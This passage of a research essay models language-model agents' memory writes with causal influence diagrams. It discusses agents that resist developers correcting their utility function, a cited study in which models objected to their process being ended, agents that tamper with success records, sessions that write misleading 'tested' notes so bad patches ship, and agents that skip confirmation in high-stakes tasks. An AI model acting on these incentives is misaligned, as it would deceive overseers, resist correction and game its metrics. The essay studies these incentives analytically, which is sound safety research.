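The realistic agent refuses, because 4 is less than 6. The theorem says that if the first policy is optimal by the realistic formula, every later version of the agent will choose actions as good, by the *original* utility function, as those the first policy would have chosen. To prove this, suppose the current policy is still optimal and the agent considers a successor that would act badly after some observation. Because the agent gives every observation a positive probability, this successor has a lower expected value than the original policy would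 have. An optimal agent therefore won't pick it, and the same reasoning applies to each successor it does pick.

The realistic agent may still make harmless changes, such as replacing its code with a faster version that behaves in the same way. The theorem also allows a successor that would act badly in situations the agent's own choices rule out. This exception could matter for an instruction file, because someone might copy the file to a project where those situations do arise.

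### Where realistic valuation falls short

Everitt and colleagues assume that the agent knows how each modification will change its behaviour. A language-model agent has to guess, because a later session may follow a new instruction, ignore it or interpret it unexpectedly. If later sessions adopt the ticket-counting line with probability p, the expected number of solved problems after the edit is 4p + 6(1 − p) = 6 − 2p. With no other benefit, a realistic agent refuses the edit if p is above zero. With the saving of 0.5, it makes the edit if p is below 0.25. An agent that thinks p is 0.1 when it is 1 will make the same edit as the ignorant agent and suffer the same loss.

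The theorem also covers only changes to the agent, so the chess player may still tamper with the chessboard program to make it report wins. Similarly, a support agent that refuses to redefine success might still alter the records it uses to count solved problems.

A realistic agent also protects the utility function it starts with, even a bad one, so it will resist if its developers try to correct it. Everitt and colleagues list two related problems. An agent whose utility function is supposed to improve as it learns will have an incentive to turn itself into one that no longer learns. An agent that sometimes tries unpromising actions to learn about the world may remove this habit because it lowers expected utility. A coding agent with the instruction "try a new approach on one task in ten" would have the same reason to delete that instruction.

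### Earlier results on self-modifying agents

The idea that an agent should judge changes to itself by its present goals is older than these theorems. Schmidhuber's Gödel machine is a program that can rewrite any part of itself once it has proved that the rewrite is useful. It starts with an ordinary problem-solver and a proof searcher, whose axioms describe the hardware, the environment, the utility function and the program's initial code. The searcher looks for a proof that switching to a new program now gives higher utility than keeping the current code. When it finds one, the machine makes the switch, which may replace the searcher itself. The utility of keeping the current code includes the chance of finding a better rewrite later, so the machine doesn't just take the first improvement it finds.

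Schmidhuber considers whether the machine could adopt a bogus utility function that assigns it large rewards. He answers that it would first have to prove the change useful by its present utility function. The ticket-counting line fails this test. But the machine must also ignore every improvement it can't prove useful, and no one can currently prove how a language model will respond to a new line of instructions, so a Gödel machine built around a language model would hardly ever edit its notes. Self-rewriting coding agents avoid this obstacle because they test their changes instead of proving them useful.

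In *Model-based Utility Functions*, Hibbard (2012) reaches a similar conclusion for an agent that maximises expected value directly. His agent also chooses an action together with its next policy, and he proves that it always chooses to keep its current policy. Since the policy includes the utility function, the agent keeps that too. He assumes that the discount rate is constant, that the environment can neither read nor change the agent's program, and that the agent changes its policy only for a strict improvement.

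The proof is by contradiction. If a different policy were strictly better, then after some observation it would choose a strictly better pair of action and successor than the optimal policy does. But the optimal policy, by definition, chooses the best pair. Hibbard showed that at least one optimal policy does not modify itself. Everitt and colleagues later removed the need for a strict improvement. Their theorem covers every optimal policy, so it does not depend on how the agent breaks ties. Hibbard's assumption about the environment fails for most language-model agents, because people and other programs can open and change their instruction files.

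Hibbard adds that the result does not prevent an agent from improving its predictions. An agent can't evaluate a better model of the world using predictions from its old one, so it has to learn the better model from its history. This suggests that recording in a notes file that a server has moved is learning, whereas an agent should evaluate in advance any edit that changes what counts as a success.

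Orseau and Ring take the opposite approach to the environment view by removing the boundary between agent and environment. They first place the agent's code and memory, which together define its policy, inside the environment. The agent proposes its next policy, but the environment determines the actual one. They then let the environment carry out the agent's computations as well. In the resulting space-time embedded agent, the "policy" at step t is part of the environment's state. One can evaluate an initial program by the expected utility of the whole sequence of states that follows from it.

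This describes a physical computer more accurately than any of the models above, but it leaves little for an influence diagram to represent. Orseau and Ring hold that only the processes that define the initial program, such as its programmers, make genuine choices. A diagram drawn on these terms would have one decision node, for the choice of that program, and none for the agent's decision to edit its notes. It therefore could not be used to ask whether the agent had an incentive to edit them.

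### Drawing a write as a change of mechanism

Unlike the diagrams used so far, mechanised causal graphs show the policy as a node. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (2023) defines them as graphs in which each ordinary variable V has one additional parent, a mechanism node Ṽ, whose value fixes how V depends on its other parents. The mechanism of a decision is its decision rule, and an agent's policy is the collection of its decision rules.

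In a post from the series *Towards Causal Foundations of Safe AGI*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues illustrate this with Mr Jones, who waters his lawn. One mechanism node represents his watering policy, and another how the grass responds to water. An arrow runs from the grass mechanism to the watering policy, because he might change his habits if someone replaced the grass with a type that needs less water. *Reasoning about Causality in Games* (2023) explains that such arrows mean agents typically choose a decision rule in light of how the rest of the situation works, including the rules behind other decisions.

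*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a mouse that can go left or right to look for cheese. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9, and the mouse slips and goes the wrong way with probability 0.25. If it tries to go right, it finds the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7. Changing the probability of cheese on the right to 0.1 in every trial is an intervention on a mechanism, and the mouse can learn to go left and will again succeed 70% of the time. Switching the cheese's position in a single trial after the mouse has finished learning is an intervention on an ordinary variable, and the mouse can't adapt to it.

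In these terms, a write can be an arrow from an action to the mechanism behind a later decision. The environment view represents the repair example as D1 → M → D2, where session 2 reads the note M and then chooses a repair. The self-modification view represents it as

D1 → D̃2 → D2,

where D̃2 is the rule by which session 2 chooses. If session 1 sees a database fault, it sets the rule to "repair the database", and expected utility is 1, just as it was with an accurate note. In the ticket example, D̃2 contains a response to every possible ticket, so a single write can change all of those responses.

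An arrow from an action to a mechanism goes beyond the published method. Kenton and colleagues allow arrows between ordinary variables, between mechanisms, and from a mechanism to the variable it governs. Their algorithm for inferring a graph from experiments returns an error if it finds any other kind of arrow. This fits their interpretation, in which the mechanisms are in place before the events of any episode.

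One way to respect the restriction is to treat session 2's rule as an ordinary variable R, with arrows D1 → R → D2. R then needs its own mechanism, which is the way the model and scaffold turn stored text into behaviour. MacDermott and colleagues similarly suggest giving mechanism nodes their own mechanism nodes, to represent an agent's preferences about its own preferences. The path rule now applies to R and allows an incentive to control it. However, R occupies the same place in this diagram as the note M did in the original.

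Kenton and colleagues also argue for including the notes in the agent. Roughly, they count a system as an agent if it would change its policy if its actions had different effects. If someone alters a heater to cool the room, an existing thermostat will carry on as before, so it is not an agent by this definition. The thermostat together with the process that created it is an agent, because designers who knew about the change would have built the thermostat differently.

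A language-model agent that edits its instructions is in a similar position to those designers. If a project renames its test command, session 1 can discover the change and correct the file, and session 2 will then run the right command without investigating. The model and the file adapt together. The comparison is limited, though, because a language model can learn from what it reads. A session that saw the new name in its context could adapt at once, even if nobody had edited the instructions.

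### Degrees of self-modification

It seems excessive to say that an agent modifies itself whenever it writes down a phone number, but a graded version of the view can treat this as a very small change and a new utility function as a large one. *Layered Mutability* (Tallam, 2026) divides a persistent language-model agent into five layers, all of them parts of the agent's internal state. The layers include memory and self-narrative, which covers character files, role prompts and other descriptions the agent reads about itself.

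| Layer | How visible changes are | Reversibility (illustrative) | Governance load (illustrative) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | Only through behaviour | 0.02 | 0.07 |
| Post-training alignment | Only through behaviour | 0.20 | 0.08 |
| Self-narrative | High | 0.95 | 0.02 |
| Memory | Medium | 0.35 | 0.61 |
| Changes to weights while in use | Very low | 0.10 | 0.90 |

Governance load is Tallam's measure of how hard a layer is for people to oversee. The formula is

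g = μ × c × (1 − r) / (o + 0.05),

where μ is how often the layer changes, c is how strongly it affects later behaviour, r is reversibility and o is how observable it is, all on a scale from 0 to 1. For memory this gives 0.70 × 0.80 × 0.65 / 0.60 = 0.61. A self-description changes more often than memory, but people can read it, compare versions and restore an old one. (In a small experiment of Tallam's, restoring the old self-description did not fully restore the old behaviour.) A reviewer can read stored memories too, but can't easily tell how strongly they will influence later decisions.

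Tallam describes the numbers as illustrative and heuristic, and they are not measurements of any system. The ranking is sensitive to them. Someone who thinks that restoring yesterday's notes from a backup undoes almost everything might set the reversibility of memory at 0.95, and memory's score would then fall from 0.61 to 0.05.

The scheme ranks changes by how hard they are to oversee, not by how much of the agent's policy they alter. It also has no separate layer for tools or for the program that runs the loop. An edit to that program is as easy to read and reverse as a change to a character file, but it can alter how the system interprets every instruction, an effect that Tallam associates with changes to weights. A grading closer to the self-modification view would measure the share of situations in which Π_M changes. A phone number affects very few situations, the ticket-counting line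 affects most of a support agent's work, and an edit that makes the loop call a different model could affect nearly everything.

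## The view that each session is a separate decision-maker

An agent may write a note for a session that has a different user, different instructions and a different measure of success. Suppose a developer asks a coding agent in the morning to get a patch released by noon, and the session leaves notes. In the afternoon, a colleague starts a new session and tells it to keep faulty code out of the product, and that session reads the notes. The same weights produce the actions of both sessions, but the two would be graded by different criteria, and nothing in the afternoon session's context makes it adopt the morning's goal. On the several-agents view, the sessions are two decision-makers, and the note is a message from one to the other.

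The best argument for this view comes from how influence diagrams define an agent. Decisions belong to the same agent if they serve the same utility, whether or not they share weights or hardware. The environment view and the self-modification view both require one utility for the whole series of sessions, and it is hard to identify one in this example.

### Does an agent keep its identity between sessions?

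Perrier and Bennett's position paper on the unstable identity of language-model agents gives this view some support. They distinguish continuity (keeping an identity during one run) from persistence (keeping it across separate runs) and argue that memory secures neither. A model's next output can depart from even a detailed stored record of past interactions, because the model samples its output at random and small changes in wording can alter the result.

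Perrier and Bennett (2026), in *Time, Identity and Consciousness in Language Model Agents*, make part of this argument precise. They break an agent's identity into ingredients, such as a name, a role and a constraint, and count an ingredient as active only if it can affect the next call. If the name is active at one step, the role at the next and the constraint at a third, an agent questioned about each in turn could answer correctly every time, even though there is no step at which all three can affect what it does. Their weak persistence score is the share of time windows in which every ingredient is active at some step. Their strong persistence score is the share in which all of them are active at the same step, so it can never be higher than the weak score.

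These arguments count against a single agent that lasts through every session, but they don't show that a session is the right unit. Random sampling and sensitivity to wording also affect separate calls within one session. The name, role and constraint can also fail to occur together within one session, which might suggest that each call is a separate decision-maker. A scaffold that loads the same complete instructions before every call could keep all three together for months. The position paper reports no experiments and concedes that the size of the problem is largely an empirical question.

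*The Persona Is Still There, but Who Is Speaking?* (2026) reports experiments showing that an agent can resume a conversation in a way that seems appropriate while identifying itself as the underlying model or scaffold rather than the persona its developer deployed. Some agents went back to calling themselves Claude, an AI assistant. The study covers one model family and one deployment setup, and it assumes that asking an agent who it is measures its identity.

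Hao and Ho (2026), in *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models*, trained five open-weight models on statements about what "I" refers to. Different versions learned to identify with their weights, their running process, their model family, their goal or their preferences. The training text contained no preferences or intentions. Before training, the models accepted an identical deployment as themselves in fewer than 1% of answers. After training, they did so in 70% of answers if they identified with their weights, 80% if with their goal, 83% if with their preferences and 0% if with their running process. What a model counts as itself thus depends heavily on its training.

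The process-trained models come closest to the several-agents view, because they learned that they end when their process ends, even if someone preserves the context. They objected 52 percentage points more often than before to a plan to end their process and hand the work to a new one with the same weights. When Hao and Ho asked which attributes a second deployment should inherit, these models also put accumulated context first 45 points more often. So a model may have preferences about what a successor remembers even if it doesn't regard the successor as itself.

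All of these were choices in short written scenarios, not edits to real notes. What a model calls itself also does not determine which utility its decisions serve, which a causal diagram must specify.

### Diagrams with several agents

Koller and Milch (2001), in *Multi-Agent Influence Diagrams for Representing and Solving Games*, extended influence diagrams to represent several agents. The graph has the same three types of node as before, but each decision and each utility belongs to a particular agent. In the notation of *Reasoning about Causality in Games*, a policy profile π contains one policy π^i for every agent i. Each agent maximises its own expected utility, EU^i(π), which includes only its own utility nodes, rather than a shared quantity V.

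A profile is a Nash equilibrium if no agent can do better by changing its own policy while the others keep theirs:

EU^i(π^i, π^−i) ≥ EU^i(σ^i, π^−i) for every agent i and every alternative policy σ^i,

where π^−i stands for the policies of everyone else. An equilibrium need not be good for anyone. It is only a situation that no agent has a reason to leave on its own.

When each session is treated as a separate decision-maker, a directed path from session 1's decision can give session 1 an incentive only if it ends at session 1's own utility, not session 2's. The path may pass through session 2's decision.

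### Preserving a successor's objective

The agents in such a diagram can be the same machine at different times. In the reward-tampering paper, Everitt and colleagues use this kind of diagram to represent a single reinforcement-learning system whose reward function can change while it runs. At each time step, the system judges all future states by its current reward function. If Θ_1 is the reward function at step 1 and Θ_2 the one at step 2, the system chooses its first action to increase R(S_t; Θ_1) and its second to increase R(S_t; Θ_2), where S_t is the state of the world at a later time t. Because these utilities differ, the two actions belong to different agents in the diagram.

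One path in the diagram matters most:

A_1 → Θ_2 → A_2 → S_3 → R_3¹.

The first agent's action A_1 can affect the second agent's reward function. That function guides the second agent's action A_2, which changes the state S_3, and the first agent scores S_3 by its own reward function, as R_3¹. The first agent can therefore gain by making sure that its successor keeps the same objective.

Whether an agent tries to protect or change its objective depends on how it plans. A TI-considering agent, like the realistic agent in the 2016 paper, expects later actions to follow whatever objective is in place at the time. A TI-ignoring agent chooses its current action as if it would also choose all later ones by its present objective, without observing any new reward function. The diagram of this plan has only one agent and no path from Θ_2 to its rewards, so the agent has no incentive to protect or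 change the objective.

Everitt and colleagues illustrate the difference in a small grid, where an agent can push rocks and diamonds into a goal area. The designer intends it to collect diamonds, but the initial reward function mistakenly rewards rocks. The user corrects the function if the agent passes by, and the agent can also alter it by stepping on certain tiles. An agent that maximises the reward it receives makes both objects valuable and collects both. A TI-considering agent avoids the user and the tiles, and collects rocks. A TI-ignoring agent doesn't avoid the user or use the tiles to alter the function, and it collects diamonds as intended.

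If a coding session were a TI-considering planner, it would have the same reason to obstruct the correction of a mistaken instruction it had adopted, provided it expected its successors to follow the corrected file. A TI-ignoring planner would not, but it would also have no reason to restore a good instruction that someone deleted by accident. According to Everitt and colleagues, the choice between the two designs depends on whether protecting the objective from accidents matters more than letting the user change it.

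They also suggest that the learning method may determine which kind of planner an agent becomes. Some versions of SARSA, an algorithm that values an action by what the agent will actually do next, may naturally be TI-considering, while Q-learning, which assumes the agent will take the best next action, may naturally be TI-ignoring. This gives little guidance about a language model that learned mainly by predicting text.

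### The three assumptions applied to an instruction file

Everitt and colleagues need three assumptions to show that preserving the objective is the only reason a TI-considering agent could have to influence its later reward function. The reward function must be private, uninformative and state-based, three conditions that the 2016 paper grouped as modification independence. They need only the private and state-based assumptions to show that a TI-ignoring agent has no incentive to influence its later reward function. They do not discuss instruction files, but each assumption can be checked against one.

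A reward function is private if it can affect the state of the world only through the agent's actions. An instruction file often isn't private, because teammates read it and other developers' agents may follow it. Everitt and colleagues mention an agent that changes its reward function to convince others that it will cooperate. A coding session could similarly add "always ask before deleting data" to its instruction file just before a reviewer decides how much access the session gets. A TI-ignoring planner could also gain from this, since the benefit comes from the reviewer's decision rather than from later sessions.

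The uninformative assumption means that the reward function contains no information about how the world will develop. A file that contains both "prefer small patches" and "the test database is wiped every night" violates this assumption. If session 1 discovers that the wipe happens at noon, a TI-considering planner may edit the file so that session 2 saves its results in time, even if the two sessions have the same objective. Preserving its objective is then no longer the agent's only possible reason for editing its instructions, so an observer who sees the edit can't conclude that the agent is trying to control its successor's goals.

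A TI-ignoring planner does not need this assumption, because it plans as if later decisions will not depend on the file. But for the same reason, it assigns no value to recording the correct time there. If facts and objectives share a file, a planner that is indifferent to its successor's objectives will also be indifferent to whether its successor gets useful facts.

Finally, a reward function is state-based if the reward depends on the state of the world and not on what the reward function has become by then. This usually holds for a session that is fixing a bug. It fails if the user asks the session to cut the instruction file to fifty lines, because the file is then part of the task. Either type of planner would then have a legitimate incentive to change the file.

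The comparison with a reward function is also loose because Θ_2 in the diagram is what the second agent maximises, while a language model may read a stated goal without adopting it. Many lines in an instruction file also concern methods rather than goals. The file's influence may therefore be too weak to make protecting a line worthwhile.

### A note about a patch

Two sessions can have conflicting interests even if neither can change the other's objective. In a hypothetical example, session 1 writes a patch and knows whether it is good. It leaves a note for session 2, which reads it and decides whether to ship the patch or rework it. Session 1 receives a reward of 1 if the patch ships, whatever its quality. Session 2 receives 1 for shipping a good patch, −1 for shipping a bad one and 0 for reworking it.

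Let Q be quality, D1 and D2 the two sessions' decisions, M the note, and U1 and U2 the two utilities. The arrows are Q → D1 → M → D2, D2 → U1, D2 → U2 and Q → U2. Session 1 may have a reason to influence the note, because of the path D1 → M → D2 → U1. But since there is no arrow from Q to U1, it has no reason of its own to make session 2 better informed about quality. For example, it might write "tested" whatever the quality.

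| Share of good patches | Notes | What session 2 does | Session 1 earns | Session 2 earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | Always "tested" | Ships all | 1 | 0.2 |
| 60% | Honest | Ships only good patches | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| 40% | Always "tested" | Reworks all | 0 | 0 |
| 40% | Always "tested" | Trusts the note and ships all | 1 | −0.2 |
| 40% | Honest | Ships only good patches | 0.4 | 0.4 |

When 60% of patches are good, even a reader who knows that the note is worthless should ship everything, because the expected value, 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2, is above zero. When 40% are good, the same reader should rework everything. In that case, both sessions would be better off with honest notes, but honesty is not an equilibrium, because if session 2 believed the word "tested", session 1 would gain by writing it on a bad patch too.

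Different wording would not help. If one note made shipping more likely than another, session 1 would choose it for good and bad patches alike. So in equilibrium, all the notes it uses must lead to shipping with the same probability. When 40% of patches are good, that probability must be zero, because session 2 would ship after every note only if it believed each time that the patch was at least 50% likely to be good, and those estimates must average 40%.

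Koller and Milch call one decision strategically relevant to another if whoever makes the second has to consider the rule behind the first to choose well. Here, each decision is strategically relevant to the other. Session 1's best choice depends on how session 2 responds to notes, and session 2's best choice depends on when session 1 writes "tested".

*On Imperfect Recall in Multi-Agent Influence Diagrams* (Fox, MacDermott and colleagues, 2023) analyses a similar case. A job applicant, who is hard-working or lazy with equal probability, sends the employer a signal. Sending it does not itself reduce the applicant's payoff. The employer gets 10 for hiring a hard worker, 0 for hiring a lazy one and 6 for hiring nobody. Both types of applicant want the job, so the employer learns nothing useful from the signal. Hiring is then worth 5 on average, so the employer prefers not to hire. Even if a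 mediator recommends a complete policy to each side in advance, the applicant gets 0 and the employer gets 6 in every equilibrium.

They find a better outcome when the mediator reveals each recommendation only when that decision arises. The mediator picks one of two signals at random and shows it only to a hard-working applicant. A lazy applicant has to guess the signal and is right half the time. The employer hires whoever sends the chosen signal, and the average payoffs rise to 3.5 for the applicant and 6.5 for the employer.

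In the patch example, a reliable test program could fill this role. It would give session 1 one of n random codes only if the patch was good, and session 2 could check the code. If the patch was bad, session 1 would have to guess the code and would be right with probability 1/n. With 40% of patches good, session 2 would earn 0.4 − 0.6/n on average, which is 0.1 with two codes and almost 0.4 with a thousand.

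Making a signal costly may not be enough to make it informative. In the job-market example from *Reasoning about Causality in Games*, a job is worth 5 to a worker, and going to university costs a hard worker 1 and a lazy one 2. If a degree guaranteed the job, the lazy worker would still gain 3 by going to university. A costly note would separate good patches from bad only if session 1 lost more by writing it for a bad patch than it gained from shipping the patch.

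### A person managing their own later memory

Economists have treated one person's earlier and later selves as players in a game, much as this view treats two runs of one model. In *Self-Confidence and Personal Motivation*, Bénabou and Tirole (2002) model a person who can influence what they will later remember about their own ability. The two selves have different interests because people give extra weight to the present.

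Suppose a task takes effort c and has probability θ of success, which yields V one period later. Let δ be the ordinary discount factor and β < 1 the extra discount on everything after the present. When the time comes, the person makes the effort only if θ > c/(βδV). Beforehand, the same person wants to make the effort whenever θ > c/(δV). With illustrative values of c = 3, V = 10, δ = 1 and β = 0.5, the earlier self wants to make the effort if the chance of success is above 30%, but the later self makes it only if the chance is above 60%.

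If the real chance of success is 50%, the earlier self can gain by making the later one more confident, for instance by lowering the probability of remembering a past failure. This is risky because, if the real chance is 20%, false confidence leads to an effort that neither self would have chosen knowing the real chance.

Bénabou and Tirole assume that the later self knows, at least partly, that its memories are selective, and so discounts flattering ones. Their model can have several equilibria, ranging from systematic denial to complete honesty with oneself. Denial also makes good news less credible, because a person who would have suppressed any failure can't be sure there wasn't one. The careful reader in the patch example has the same problem. Every patch comes with a note that it was tested, so the reader can't tell which ones were, and reworks good patches too.

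This model is useful even if the person is not literally two people. It shows that one brain and a lasting record do not guarantee honest communication over time. But the earlier self in the model cares about the later outcome, whereas session 1 gains nothing from a good patch beyond its release. The conflict between sessions also does not require a language model to have a human-like bias towards the present. It is enough that each session's success depends only on its own assigned goal.

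### Whether shared weights and a shared task remove the conflict

An obvious objection is that two sessions of the same model working on the same project have nothing to disagree about. This combines the claim that sharing weights rules out disagreement with the claim that sharing a task does, and the first claim is much weaker than the second.

Fox and colleagues' method can represent shared weights as a single mechanism node for the decision rule, with an arrow to each decision that uses it. But a rule can produce different behaviour in different contexts. One model can write a patch when prompted for a release and reject the same patch when prompted for a review. The shared node means that the two sessions would respond alike to the same context, not that they have the same utility.

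Sharing a rule can cause difficulties even when the goal is the same. Fox and colleagues discuss the absent-minded driver, who passes two exits and can't tell which one she has reached. Leaving at the first is worth 0, leaving at the second is worth 4, and driving past both is worth 1. She must use the same rule at both exits, so a fixed choice earns at most 1. Leaving with probability 1/3 at each exit earns 4/3 on average. If she could tell the exits apart, she would earn 4. Orseau and Ring's deterministic agent was trapped for the same reason.

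A shared task is a better reply. If both sessions in the patch example receive session 2's utility, session 1 gains nothing by getting a bad patch shipped. When 60% of patches are good, honest notes then give each session a utility of 0.6. The sessions are now a team, and the several-agents view adds little here because limited-memory diagrams represent a team and one forgetful agent in the same way.

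However, a common goal does not guarantee useful notes. If session 2 ignores the notes, session 1 loses nothing by always writing "tested", and session 2 then has no reason to start reading a note that is always the same. This is an equilibrium even with a common goal, and each session gets 0.2. Shared weights help here, because two sessions of one model are likely to understand a plain sentence in the same way and so avoid this equilibrium.

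Training one model on the *sum* of the two original utilities differs from giving its sessions a common task. Shipping a good patch would give a total of 2, while shipping a bad one would give 1 − 1 = 0, the same as reworking it. An honest note about a bad patch would therefore score no better than a misleading one that session 2 believes. If session 2 lost two units instead of one when a bad patch shipped, the total for shipping it would be −1, and honesty would be strictly better.

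The reply therefore holds when each session's success depends on the final result in the same way. Long software projects with a common checklist of features come close to this. But if the developer scores each session by the number of features it marks complete, an early session can raise its score by marking untested features complete, and a later session will have to deal with the faults.

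## Whether the three views reach different conclusions

If an agent has one fixed objective, each write has the same expected utility under the environment view as under the self-modification view. This follows from how the self-modification view defines Π_M. For any fixed text m, a policy π(a | o, m) that also reads an observation o is a rule π_m(a | o) from observations alone to actions. The policy is therefore also a family of policies, one for each text, and writing m selects one of them. Whether the write is described as supplying an input or changing the policy, the same actions follow with the same probabilities.

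### The repair example on both views

The check below simply applies the definitions of a policy and of expected utility. It is not a published theorem. Let f be the fault, m the note and d the repair. On the environment view,

V = Σ_f P(f) Σ_m π1(m | f) Σ_d π2(d | m) U(f, d).

On the self-modification view, session 1 chooses a rule for session 2. Let r_m be the rule that picks repair d with probability π2(d | m), and let session 1 choose r_m whenever it would have written m. Then

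V = Σ_f P(f) Σ_m π1(m | f) Σ_d r_m(d) U(f, d).

The two sums are equal term by term. On both views, an accurate note is worth 1 and a blank note is worth 0.5. Storage that swaps the two words a fifth of the time gives 0.8, because the write then installs the wrong rule. So we can't tell which diagram is right by watching which notes an agent prefers to write.

The equality holds only if the self-modification diagram is limited to rules that some available note would produce. If session 2 always repairs the database, every note leads to the same rule and V is 0.5. If the diagram instead let session 1 set the rule freely, V would be 1, which no note can achieve.

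*The Value of Memory in Language Agents* (Lin, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of a note that its reader fails to use. In a slightly simplified version, an agent must say whether project A is ready, whether project B is ready, and whether both are. Each project is independently ready with probability 1/2. A mistake about a single project adds 1/4 to the loss, and a mistake about the pair adds 1/2. Without any notes, the lowest possible expected loss is 3/8. A note about project A lowers it to 1/4 for the best possible reader, so the note is worth 1/8. But a reader that answers "not ready" to every question unless it knows about both projects still has an expected loss of 3/8, so the note is worth nothing to it. In self-modification terms, the notes "A is ready" and "A is not ready" select the same rule in that reader.

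Researchers have long put the same kind of memory in different places. *Learning Finite-State Controllers for Partially Observable Environments* (2013) puts it inside the policy, which is learned by gradually adjusting its parameters. Toro Icarte and colleagues put it in the environment. Peshkin and colleagues mention an earlier method that learns a finite sequence of memoryless policies, which is close to the family π_m.

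A recent experiment shows why the location of the boundary may matter less than it seems. *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood* (2026) compares one agent that plays eight lives and keeps its whole history with a chain of eight agents that play one life each and inherit only a 300-character note. The chain loses knowledge, and telling the writers what to do does not help. This loss may come from how little each writer has seen, which is only the previous note and one life, rather than from using eight agents instead of one. In a printed example that keeps the 300-character limit but lets the writer read the record of every earlier life, the notes state the rule of the game. The original chain lacked an information link into the decision about what to write, and both views can represent that link.

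### What the choice of view still changes

The views differ in which experiments they can represent. The environment diagram keeps the note separate from the rule for reading it, so an experimenter can replace either one without changing the other. *New Model, Old Habits* (2026) replaces the reader. It summarises each earlier session and gives the summaries to a different model, along with the user's original requests. A diagram in which D1 sets session 2's whole rule in one step can't represent this experiment unless we add the variable R from the self-modification view, with its own mechanism node.

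*The Memory Trap* (Liang, Fernández Fisac and colleagues, 2026) compared sessions with and without memory across six frontier models. After users had asked agents to skip confirmation during low-stakes coding chores, the agents also skipped confirmation and checking in simulated high-stakes tasks. The paper found that such failures can begin when the agent writes too general a note, or when a later session applies a note too broadly. A diagram that merges the note with its reader can't distinguish these two sources of failure.

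The views can also differ over whose objective governs later decisions. The equality above used a single U, so it doesn't cover sessions with conflicting goals. If the sessions share a goal, the several-agents view gives the same values as the other two, and experiments may not distinguish it from them either. The method in *Discovering Agents* groups decisions by the utilities they respond to. When Kenton and colleagues apply it to a human and a robot with a shared utility, it wrongly identifies them as one agent. MacDermott and colleagues suggest a graded alternative, in which a system is more coherent when the goals behind its different decisions are more similar. On that measure, two sessions could be largely but not entirely one agent.

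Splitting a system into several agents can also hide an incentive. Kenton and colleagues discuss a learning system in which a critic predicts the reward for each action and an actor takes whichever action the critic rates highest. The critic's utility is the accuracy of its predictions. If a diagram shows only the critic as a decision-maker, nothing in the system appears to be trying to influence the reward, although the system as a whole is. A coarser diagram, which treats actor and critic as one agent, shows the incentive. The same could happen with two sessions if one earns its reward for accurate notes about which methods work and the other uses whatever method the notes recommend. Neither may look as if it is steering the result.

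The third difference arises when the agent can write the code that reads memory. In the earlier example of Claude Code's index file, line 250 had no information link to the next session because the program loads only the first 200 lines. If the agent can raise that limit, line 250 can affect the next decision, so the diagram needs a node for the limit and an arrow from line 250 to the context. The path rule then no longer excludes an incentive to influence that line. As an agent becomes able to edit more of its scaffold, the diagram needs more arrows and can rule out fewer incentives.

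Kenton and colleagues add that one can trust this kind of graphical analysis only if no mechanism other than the decision rules has incoming arrows. A fixed retrieval program meets this condition, but one that the developer retrains on the agent's notes does not, because how it works then depends on how the agent writes.

### Input or program

There is no sharp formal boundary between input and program, because an interpreter is a program that takes other programs as its input. For example, the Python interpreter reads a script as a text file, although the script's author thinks of it as a program. Calling notes inputs and scaffold code part of the policy therefore doesn't settle the matter. If m includes everything the agent can write, including the retrieval rules and main loop, then the fixed policy that reads m shrinks to little more than the computer's interpreter, and the equality above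 still holds. Conversely, one can treat a phone number in a notes file as part of the program.

*Anatomy of Agentic Memory* draws the line at the weights, and the case for doing so is practical. The weights are usually the same in every session, the agent usually can't change them, and a developer can test one set of weights with many different notes.

Text that a model reads also takes effect less reliably than a program run by an interpreter. *AdaMem* (Wang, 2026) gave an agent written rules about what each user wanted it to remember, and revised the rules after feedback. The test used five ten-week stories with six recurring characters. Better rules did not reliably make the agent more selective about what it stored later. Because a language model may not follow a written rule, one has to measure how it responds.

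Drawing the line at the weights is less useful if the agent can change which model the program calls, or if the notes will still be used after the model is replaced. A more general approach is to treat something as fixed if nobody in the diagram can change it during the period under study, and to make everything else a variable. The boundary then depends on the question, which seems unavoidable. Kenton and colleagues point out that whether a variable counts as a decision, a utility or a chance event depends on which other variables the modeller includes. If a diagram leaves out a decision but includes its direct effects, their method labels the effects as decisions. A diagram that included a notes file but not the session that wrote it could therefore show the file as a decision-maker.

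### Announcing that nobody will read the notes

When a diagram is in doubt, one can test it with the method in *Discovering Agents*, by changing one mechanism in advance, holding the others fixed and checking whether a policy adapts. For memory, one could tell an agent before it starts that nobody will read its notes, and see whether it stops putting effort into writing them.

Suppose writing the note in the repair example lowers the agent's utility by 0.1. Writing then yields 1 − 0.1 = 0.9 if session 2 will read the note and 0.4 if it won't, while not writing yields 0.5 either way. An agent that writes for the sake of session 2 should stop when it hears the announcement that session 2 won't read the note, while one that writes out of habit will carry on and get 0.4 instead of 0.5. Secretly deleting the notes afterwards would not distinguish these agents, because neither would have had a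 chance to respond.

A further step is to test whether an agent values something as a means or as an end. In the mouse example, the mouse stops adapting to how slippery the ice is if the cheese no longer depends on the mouse's position, which shows that it valued its position only as a means. Similarly, one could keep the announcement in place and vary how reliable the storage is. An agent that still makes extra copies when storage is unreliable is treating the stored notes as valuable in themselves, perhaps because its training rewarded them.

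With a language model, the announcement is text in the context, which again raises the question of whether it is an input or a change to the policy. If the policy is the rule fixed by the weights, the announcement changes only what the model observes, and the policy does not adapt. For a similar reason, Kenton and colleagues do not generally count a trained reinforcement-learning policy as an agent, although they do count the process that trained it. A test of that process would train one copy of the model where later sessions read the notes and another where they don't, and compare how much each writes. MacDermott and colleagues are more willing to count language models as agents, because a prompt can teach them some things. The announcement tests the model together with its context, which is the system most developers want to know about.

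A real experiment would need several controls. An agent may keep writing because it has a standing instruction to save its progress, like the one that comes with Anthropic's memory tool, because it doesn't believe the announcement, or because it can use the notes later in the same session. It may also take the announcement as a hint not to write, so a comparison group should receive an equally prominent announcement that doesn't affect the notes' usefulness, such as a change to the folder's name.

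No published experiment appears to have run this test on memory writes, but two existing setups could be adapted for it. *LLMs Can't Play Hangman* (2026) uses a prompt that warns the agent its reasoning will be lost once it responds and tells it to save anything useful. An experimenter could instead tell the agent that its reasoning will be kept. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) makes controlled changes to an agent's environment and compares its behaviour with the optimal policy. An experimenter could make the same comparison while varying the penalty for writing a note.

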